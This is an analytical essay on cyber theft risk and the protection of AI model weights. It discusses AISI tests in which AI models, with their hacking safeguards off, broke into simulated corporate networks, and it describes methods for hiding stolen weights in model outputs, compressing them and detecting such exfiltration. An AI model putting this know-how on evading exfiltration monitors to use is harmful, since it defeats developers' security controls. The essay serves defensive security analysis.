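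Repairing defences therefore helps against theft as long as it happens before the thief copies the secret. If an organisation expels an intruder at the sixth layer and resets the passwords, it has restored its defences and the secret is still safe. The same repairs made after the copying protect only what the thief has not yet taken.

### Intrusions found late

Defenders often discover intruders too late to prevent theft. In the cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intrusions that used Brickstorm, malware that hackers plant on network equipment, went undiscovered for nearly 400 days.

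Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to a group of attackers who stay hidden for longer, often in equipment such as routers that security software does not monitor well. The rise does not show that defenders became worse at noticing intruders. Organisations were the first to notice the intrusion in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent.

These figures cover only detected intrusions, so the true typical dwell time for espionage may be longer. Kutscher points out that many organisations delete their network logs after 90 days. An organisation that discovers a spy after 122 days may therefore have no record of how the spy got in or what they took during the first month. OPM similarly could not reconstruct its earliest intrusion.

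Late discovery also makes defenders overconfident. An organisation usually knows within hours that its systems are down, so it can count outages and estimate how often attacks succeed. But if one of 50 theft attempts succeeds each year and the organisation takes 400 days to notice, it may finish its first year believing that it stopped all 50.

Even a record of no successful thefts would be weak evidence of safety. To be 95 per cent sure that no more than 0.02 per cent of attempts on its ten-year secret succeed, a company would have to see about 14,000 independent attempts fail in a row, which would take more than 280 years at 50 attempts a year. For a secret that has to last only four months, the target is an easier 0.6 per cent, but confirming it would still take about 470 failed attempts, or more than nine years. Defenders of valuable secrets have to rely on tests and on judgements about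 their systems, because their own history can't show that they are safe enough.

Faster detection reduces the loss when the secret is a stream of new information, such as a company's email. Expelling the intruder protects every later message, as new keys protected the US Navy's later signals after the Walker arrests. An intruder who reads email for 122 days in a year sees about a third of that year's messages, while one caught after 14 days sees about 4 per cent. Detection time affects this loss in roughly the way recovery time affects the loss from an outage. This holds only for new messages, because a thief can copy the old ones soon after arriving.

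### Many small secrets, or one large one

An organisation with a thousand separate secrets can survive a theft more easily than one with a single secret. Suppose each successful attempt copies one of a thousand equally valuable files, chosen at random. After ten successes over ten years, about 99 per cent of the files would still be secret. The owner could tolerate these losses in the way it tolerates outages, although they might not be tolerable to the people described in the stolen files.

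This works only if a thief who gets one file doesn't get the others. OPM had records on millions of people, but the intruders copied them in bulk, so the calculation should count them as only a few secrets. Dividing the files among separate systems with separate passwords would have brought the agency closer to the thousand-file example.

AI may combine many small secrets into large ones. Lohn gives the example of a model trained on a large collection of classified documents. Agencies now keep such documents in compartments so that no single person can copy everything. Stealing the model would be close to stealing the whole collection, though probably less damaging because a model may not reproduce all its training data. A thief would still have one target instead of thousands. A personal assistant that learned from everything its owner did would create the same problem for that person.

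### Deadly outages and harmless thefts

Disruption, like theft, can cause harm that engineers cannot repair. An outage at a hospital can kill patients, for example, so the survival formula applies to outages too. If each of the ten outages in ten years had a 1 per cent chance of causing a death, the chance of getting through the decade without a death would be about 90 per cent. Hospitals have good reason to keep paper procedures as well as backups, because the procedures let them treat patients while the computers are down.

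Attackers are also making repairs harder. According to Kutscher, ransomware groups increasingly target backups and the systems that manage logins and virtual machines, so that victims have to pay or rebuild from scratch. If this stretched each outage in the example from 10 days to 40, the organisation would be down for about a tenth of the time. How much failure defenders can tolerate therefore depends on whether their backups survive an attack.

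Many thefts, however, do little damage. A thief may take an outdated file, fail to understand it or be arrested before using it, as the Capital One thief was. If only one theft in ten caused serious harm, the organisation in the example would have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it for ten years, much better than its chance of keeping the secret. An owner can improve this figure by encrypting files, deleting old ones and preparing for misuse of stolen ones. The figure for model weights is unknown because no theft from a frontier developer has become public.

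### AI and the number of attempts

The supply of skilled attackers has limited the number of serious attacks, because a break-in has usually needed a person to direct it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that replacing this labour with AI could produce far more attacks. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* similarly argues that AI agents can be useful to criminals without being more skilled than the best hackers, because they can surpass them in speed, scale or range.

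The strongest recent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well advanced AI models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke into a much harder range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

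The Zero Energy range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. They had to gain control of the research network by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they planned experiments, built their own tools and combined what they learned from different machines. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used the range.

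Attempts were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the lower price, the 50 attempts in the example would cost $8,400, far less than hiring a skilled hacker for a year.

The Zero Energy test differed from an attack on a real network in several important ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, so the test left out the detection that Lohn's defenders depend on. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials, and the network was small, with no cloud services. Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

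A mistake in the range's router also helped the models by letting them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. This makes the test a weaker measure of the models' skill, but it shows how one error can remove several layers of defence at once, and real companies make such mistakes too.

AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow. It described the results as a minimum, because better tools, larger budgets or human help might improve them. Eight months of results on a handful of ranges are a short record for predicting a trend, but the best models now solve problems on which a recent one failed completely.

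Most attackers cannot use versions of these models without safeguards, but they may soon have something similar. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models should match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, between January and April 2027.

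Attackers have already used AI in thefts. Lawfare reports that hacktivists used Claude in a cyberattack on Mexico's government in February and stole more than 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. But Mandiant's investigators did not think AI directly caused breaches in 2025, and they blamed the vast majority on ordinary human and organisational failures. It is therefore reasonable to expect more theft attempts in the coming years, but the 2025 figures do not yet show that AI has caused an increase.

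Suppose AI multiplies the number of independent attempts by ten, to 500 a year, and also lets defenders restore their systems ten times faster. An organisation that worries about outages is no worse off, because ten one-day outages take up the same 2.7 per cent of the year as one ten-day outage. But an owner who had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret for four months now has only a 35 per cent chance. Lohn found something similar for detection. If attackers and defenders speed up equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can fit more attacks into the same period.

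The owner of the secret can regain the 90 per cent chance only by letting fewer attempts through. On Lohn's assumptions this need not be very expensive, since three more layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time would more than offset a tenfold rise in attempts. But the layers would have to be independent, and AI would have to be no better than earlier attackers at getting through each one. Zero Energy gives some reason to doubt the second condition, because newer models beat defences that had stopped every attempt by an older one.

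Defenders can also use cheap attempts to attack their own networks. At $168 each, the 470 failed attempts needed to check a 0.6 per cent success rate would cost about $80,000. They could run at the same time, so the company would not have to wait nine years for real attackers to make them. The result would be less reassuring than 470 independent failures, because hundreds of runs by the same model may all miss the same way in.

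## What can stop or slow the copying, and what does tracing a copy achieve?

Even a company that attacks its own network to find and fix weaknesses has to assume that someone will eventually get in. It can still limit how much an intruder finds and how fast they can copy it. Owners of records have the most options, because they can delete, divide or lock away much of what they hold. Model weights have to be in a computer's memory whenever the model runs, so developers depend more on guarding a few copies and slowing outgoing data.

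### Holding less

A thief can copy only the files a system still holds, so keeping less data limits the loss. Fireworks did not store its customers' card numbers, so the intruders of October 2026 could not take them. Cursor still had records of coding sessions from 2025, and the attacker would have found far fewer if the company had deleted them after 90 days. In 2015 OPM said the theft had very probably affected anyone it had investigated since 2000. OPM needed some old files to renew clearances, but it did not need to keep all of them on a network that a contractor's login could reach.

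Splitting a secret helps only if one break-in doesn't expose all the parts. Suppose a company splits the key to its files between two systems, so that a thief needs both halves, and each system has a 10 per cent chance of being broken into each year. The yearly chance of losing the key is 1 per cent if the break-ins are independent, but 10 per cent if one administrator's password opens both systems.

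Encryption replaces a large secret with a small one, which the owner then has to protect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thief who copies an encrypted backup of a model needs only a short key to open it. The weights may fill a terabyte, while a common type of key is 32 bytes long. The key therefore belongs on a separate system, preferably in a device that decrypts files on request and never releases the key.

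Such a device will still decrypt files for an intruder who has a valid login, so the owner also has to limit how much each login can open. OPM's background files covered 19.7 million applicants. With a limit of 50 files a day, copying them all through one login would have taken more than 1,000 years. The limit would have to apply to administrators too, because an intruder with their access could otherwise copy the whole database at once.

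### RAND's security levels

Most later work on protecting model weights takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery and breaking into the building. They estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker and defined a security level to match each class.

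| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
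| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, the top level, than for the others. A system at SL4 should be likely to stop most of the attacks in its row, but RAND says only that a developer could plausibly claim the same for a system at SL5. All the levels rest on expert judgement, because nobody can hire 1,000 specialists for several years to test a company.

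RAND's first recommended steps resemble those for records. Developers should keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access, and harden the software through which everyone else uses the model. SL5 would also need isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data and special hardware, which RAND thought might take about five years to develop.

Developers have published little that places them on this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, then its newest model, including limits on outgoing data. It intended them to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is roughly SL3 without protection against sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its safety framework to recommend protection for models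 that reach certain dangerous abilities, but these recommendations do not show which level the company has reached.

Outside estimates have been lower. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a fictional company representing the leading American developer. It places the company at SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3 and far from able to keep out a determined state. Kokotajlo and his colleagues made this forecast without access to the companies' systems. The break-in at OpenAI in July 2026, when three researchers reached its main code repository, suggests that at least some systems at a leading developer were below SL3. OpenAI keeps its weights elsewhere, so the incident is little evidence of how well it protects them.

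### The draft standard for SL5

The most detailed public plan for reaching the top security level, SL5, comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 that consulted security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, which implies that none had reached it when the draft plan appeared. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the measures that take longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

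Their design puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights sit within that network in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. The enclaves run only code the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and staff must carry anything larger on encrypted disks. Two authorised people must approve operations on the weights or their keys, and one of them must have passed the strictest background checks. The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, so they have shielded walls and no wireless devices.

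The limit on outgoing data matters most, because it works even if nobody notices the intruder. For the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least two years, the enclave can send out no more than about 1.4 gigabytes a day. If the thief could first shrink the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the limit would have to fall to about 86 megabytes a day. If the thief could shrink them to a hundredth, it would have to fall to about 14 megabytes.

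Even a limit of 14 megabytes allows more than two million English words, which might be enough for a research team using a model in house. It would not be enough if the developer also sold access to the same weights to millions of people. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 600 gigabytes of plain text. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research, whose best models would be worth more inside the company than on sale.

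The document lists several unsolved problems. Private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can, so they may need government help. Training one model across several distant sites may become impossible if the sites can exchange weights only by disk. Developers also have to bring in outside data for training, and nobody has a reliable way to detect material planted there to corrupt a model. The document is version 0.1, and substantial revisions are expected.

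### Copying as a race

Where a limit cannot be that tight, defenders have to notice the theft before it finishes. If copying takes *T* days and the chance of noticing it on any given day is *q*, the thief finishes unseen with probability

(1 − *q*)^*T*

If *q*, the daily chance of detection, is 2 per cent, a thief who needs one day succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and one who needs 34 days succeeds about half the time. Slowing the copying therefore helps the defender even if detection gets no better.

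Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast leak ends before anyone can react, so only an automatic limit can stop it. This could happen if an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each sends out a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate leak lasts days or weeks, so staff have time to investigate. A slow leak lasts months or years, and the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

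One study considered a thief who controls the servers that run a model and sends the weights out inside its ordinary answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company records each seed, a separate and better-guarded server can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same answer. Rounding differences between machines leave only about 2 per cent of tokens in doubt. A thief has to alter the answers to carry stolen data, and so few changes can pass as rounding differences that the theft becomes either visible or very slow.

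Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, and the company can check a random sample. If 1 per cent of messages carried stolen data, a sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. One such message may not be enough to raise the alarm, because each comparison gives only statistical evidence. For the same chance of including at least 100, the company would have to check about 12,500 messages.

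In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, the method limited a thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing traffic if they were to avoid detection. The paper applies this to a one-terabyte model whose service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. Stealing it would take about one day without the checks and more than 200 days with them. If the thief has a 2 per cent chance of being detected each day, the chance of finishing undetected falls from 98 per cent to about 2 per cent.

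The rate of false alarms is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for it. The abstract puts the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01 per cent. A service that produced a billion tokens a day would have up to 10 million false alarms at the higher rate and 100,000 at the lower. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the charts plot the rate in per cent. But the tests used roughly 250,000 tokens, so that figure would rest on about 25 flagged tokens. At either rate, staff could not investigate every alarm and would have to look for accounts or machines with unusually many. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open how to do this.

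The estimate also holds only if the thief does not control the checking server, the logs or the choice of which answers to check. It does not cover any other way weights can escape, such as through a stolen disk, an engineer's account or, as with Meta's and Mistral's models, a trusted recipient who passes the files on.

### Shrinking the weights

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression works much better for theft than for ordinary use, because a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training, at far less cost than building a model from scratch. A company that compresses a model to save money needs it to run well immediately. The paper claims that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss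 of quality, which would cut some thefts from months to days.

They calculated how long it would take to steal a model of 1.8 trillion weights, roughly the size they assume for GPT-4, if an attacker removed data at the highest rate they thought could go unnoticed. Through a service that produces only text, the theft would take about 16 years at full size, or six months if the model were first shrunk to 1/32 of its size. If users also received one image a day, it would take about four months at full size and four days after shrinking. Images and sound need far more outgoing data than text, so a thief can hide more stolen data in the normal traffic.

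The smaller figure has better evidence than the larger one. The researchers shrank a model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, which they call a factor of 16, although it is closer to 14 if the original used 16 bits. After repair training, the model scored 54.9 per cent on a standard test of general knowledge, against 56.5 for the original. A model of 7 billion weights, shrunk to about a tenth of its size, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, though the researchers gave it much less repair training.

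The claim that a model can be shrunk 100 times comes from measuring how closely the shrunken weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals. The researchers did not have the resources to test what the shrunken model could still do. Larger models did seem easier to shrink, which is a reason to take the claim seriously, but nobody has shown that a model of any size still works after shrinking by that much.

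The next table combines the two papers' estimates. It starts with the 200 days that a theft would take with checks on the answers, then divides that time by 16 and by 100. It uses four daily chances of detection. Two of them, 4.8 and 0.57 per cent, would produce Mandiant's median times to discovery, which are 14 days for intrusions in general and 122 days for espionage. The other two are the 2 per cent from the example above and the 0.1 per cent that Brown and colleagues assumed.

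| Time to copy a one-terabyte model | 4.8% a day | 2% a day | 0.57% a day | 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (no checks) | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 200 days (checks) | Under 0.01% | 2% | 32% | 82% |
| 12.5 days (checks, weights 16 times smaller) | 54% | 78% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 days (checks, weights 100 times smaller) | 91% | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |

Slowing the theft to 200 days nearly defeats a thief if defenders notice intrusions as well as Mandiant's typical client does, but it barely helps if their daily chance of noticing one is 0.1 per cent. Shrinking the weights by a factor of 16 cancels most of the benefit of slowing the theft at every detection rate in the table.

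The table probably makes theft look easier than it is in some respects. Many developers already run their models at half or a quarter of full size, so a thief could not shrink those by a further 16 times. Shrinking a model also uses the developer's own machines, and somebody might notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores both this and the greater risk of detection when a thief copies faster. On the other hand, Mandiant's medians include only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so the true daily chances of detection are lower. Nobody has tested the checks against a thief who also shrinks the weights.

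A developer can raise the chance of detecting a theft or limit how much data leaves its servers. The researchers suggest keeping the weights on separate servers from those that produce images and sound, so that the servers holding the weights need to send out only text. If a theft takes 200 days, the thief also ends up with an older model, and open-weight models catch up in less time than that on average.

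Brown and colleagues tried to make the weights harder to steal, with little success. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They also considered regularly changing the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, but an attacker could undo much of this with standard mathematics.

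### Weights on rented machines

Many developers rent computers in other companies' data centres, where a thief might read the weights without breaking into the developer's software. Another customer's machine or a dishonest technician could capture the contents of a chip's memory, or data on its way to the chip. Software for running models normally stores the weights in long, orderly blocks, so even a raw capture can reveal the model.

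Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, tested software that scatters the weights around the chip's memory and fills spare capacity on the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic. Without this defence, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory capture in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. In another test, the defence cut a small copied model's accuracy from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between its two possible answers. They simulated the attack in this second test because they did not have the equipment to carry it out.

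Tests of the software's effect on speed used three models with between 8 and 30 billion weights. The software caused no measurable delay once a model was running. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and each rearrangement of memory took between 1.5 and 3 seconds. Confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program from the rest of the machine, typically slows a model's responses by 10 to 20 per cent.

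CloakLM does not protect against an intruder who controls the developer's own software, because that software has to track where it put each piece. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make rebuilding the model cost more than training an equivalent one. Eight hours of failed attempts fall far short of showing that, and the attacks they tried were designed for the orderly storage that CloakLM removes. A thief who knew the pieces were scattered might find a better method.

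### What a watermark can prove

A forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights, can show where a stolen copy came from, though it does not prevent theft. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the mark recorded when and where the company had loaded the weights. Adding one to a single layer of a model took about a tenth of a second on one chip, so a company could give every server's copy its own mark. If a stolen copy turned up, investigators could identify the server it came from and when it was loaded there, then look for the weakness or the person responsible.

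The mark survived ordinary further training, and the researchers recovered the full message without error. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark, and they report no test of whether it survives the heavy compression they expect thieves to use. If compression erased the mark during the theft, the mark would be useless against the attack the paper describes.

Reading the mark also requires access to the weights. Mistral could examine its leaked model in 2024 because somebody had posted the files publicly. If an intelligence service ran a stolen model on its own computers, the owner would have nothing to examine. If a thief sold access to the model, outsiders would see only its answers. They would need some other reason to suspect theft before a court or an informant could get them the weights.

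Proof of origin is useful mainly against people who can be punished. A developer could use it to ask a website to remove the files, sue a company that had built a product on them, or support criminal charges against an employee. A government could use it to justify sanctions. The prospect of being identified may also deter insiders from leaking a model. None of these measures would disable copies already downloaded.

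### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also reduce what a thief gains by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the thief would have to teach the model what it lacks. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested how much work that takes. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter searched for suspicious terms and passed the documents it found to a second program for a closer check.

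The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training could withstand. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did as well as the others.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the question or gave them a search tool that found it, so a thief with good sources could supply at least some of what the filter had removed. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, which may be better at working out missing facts from general science. A state with its own biologists would lose less from the filtering than a small group relying on the model for expertise.

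### Tying weights to particular chips

The nearest equivalent to revocation for model weights would be to make them run only on approved machines. A developer would encrypt the weights so that only keys built into particular chips could decrypt them. A thief who took the encrypted file could not read it without one of those keys, and the developer could refuse to authorise any new machine.

This works only if the weights never leave the chip in readable form. The chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and anyone who captures them at that point can use them on other hardware. Jain and colleagues note that confidential computing on current chips controls who may read the chip's main memory but does not encrypt its contents, because constant decryption would slow the model too much. Somebody with physical access and the right equipment might still read the weights.

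Thiergart and colleagues identify further gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, so a fault there could expose the weights. Chip makers also generally do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. The draft standard calls for chips that control their own memory, prove their identity, refuse unapproved code and detect tampering. A chip that detects tampering might erase its sensitive data. A research design from 2024 removes the need to trust the main processor, but turning such designs into products takes years, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to involve chip makers now. Even a reliable lock would protect only encrypted copies, and a thief who took the readable weights before the developer introduced it could keep using them.
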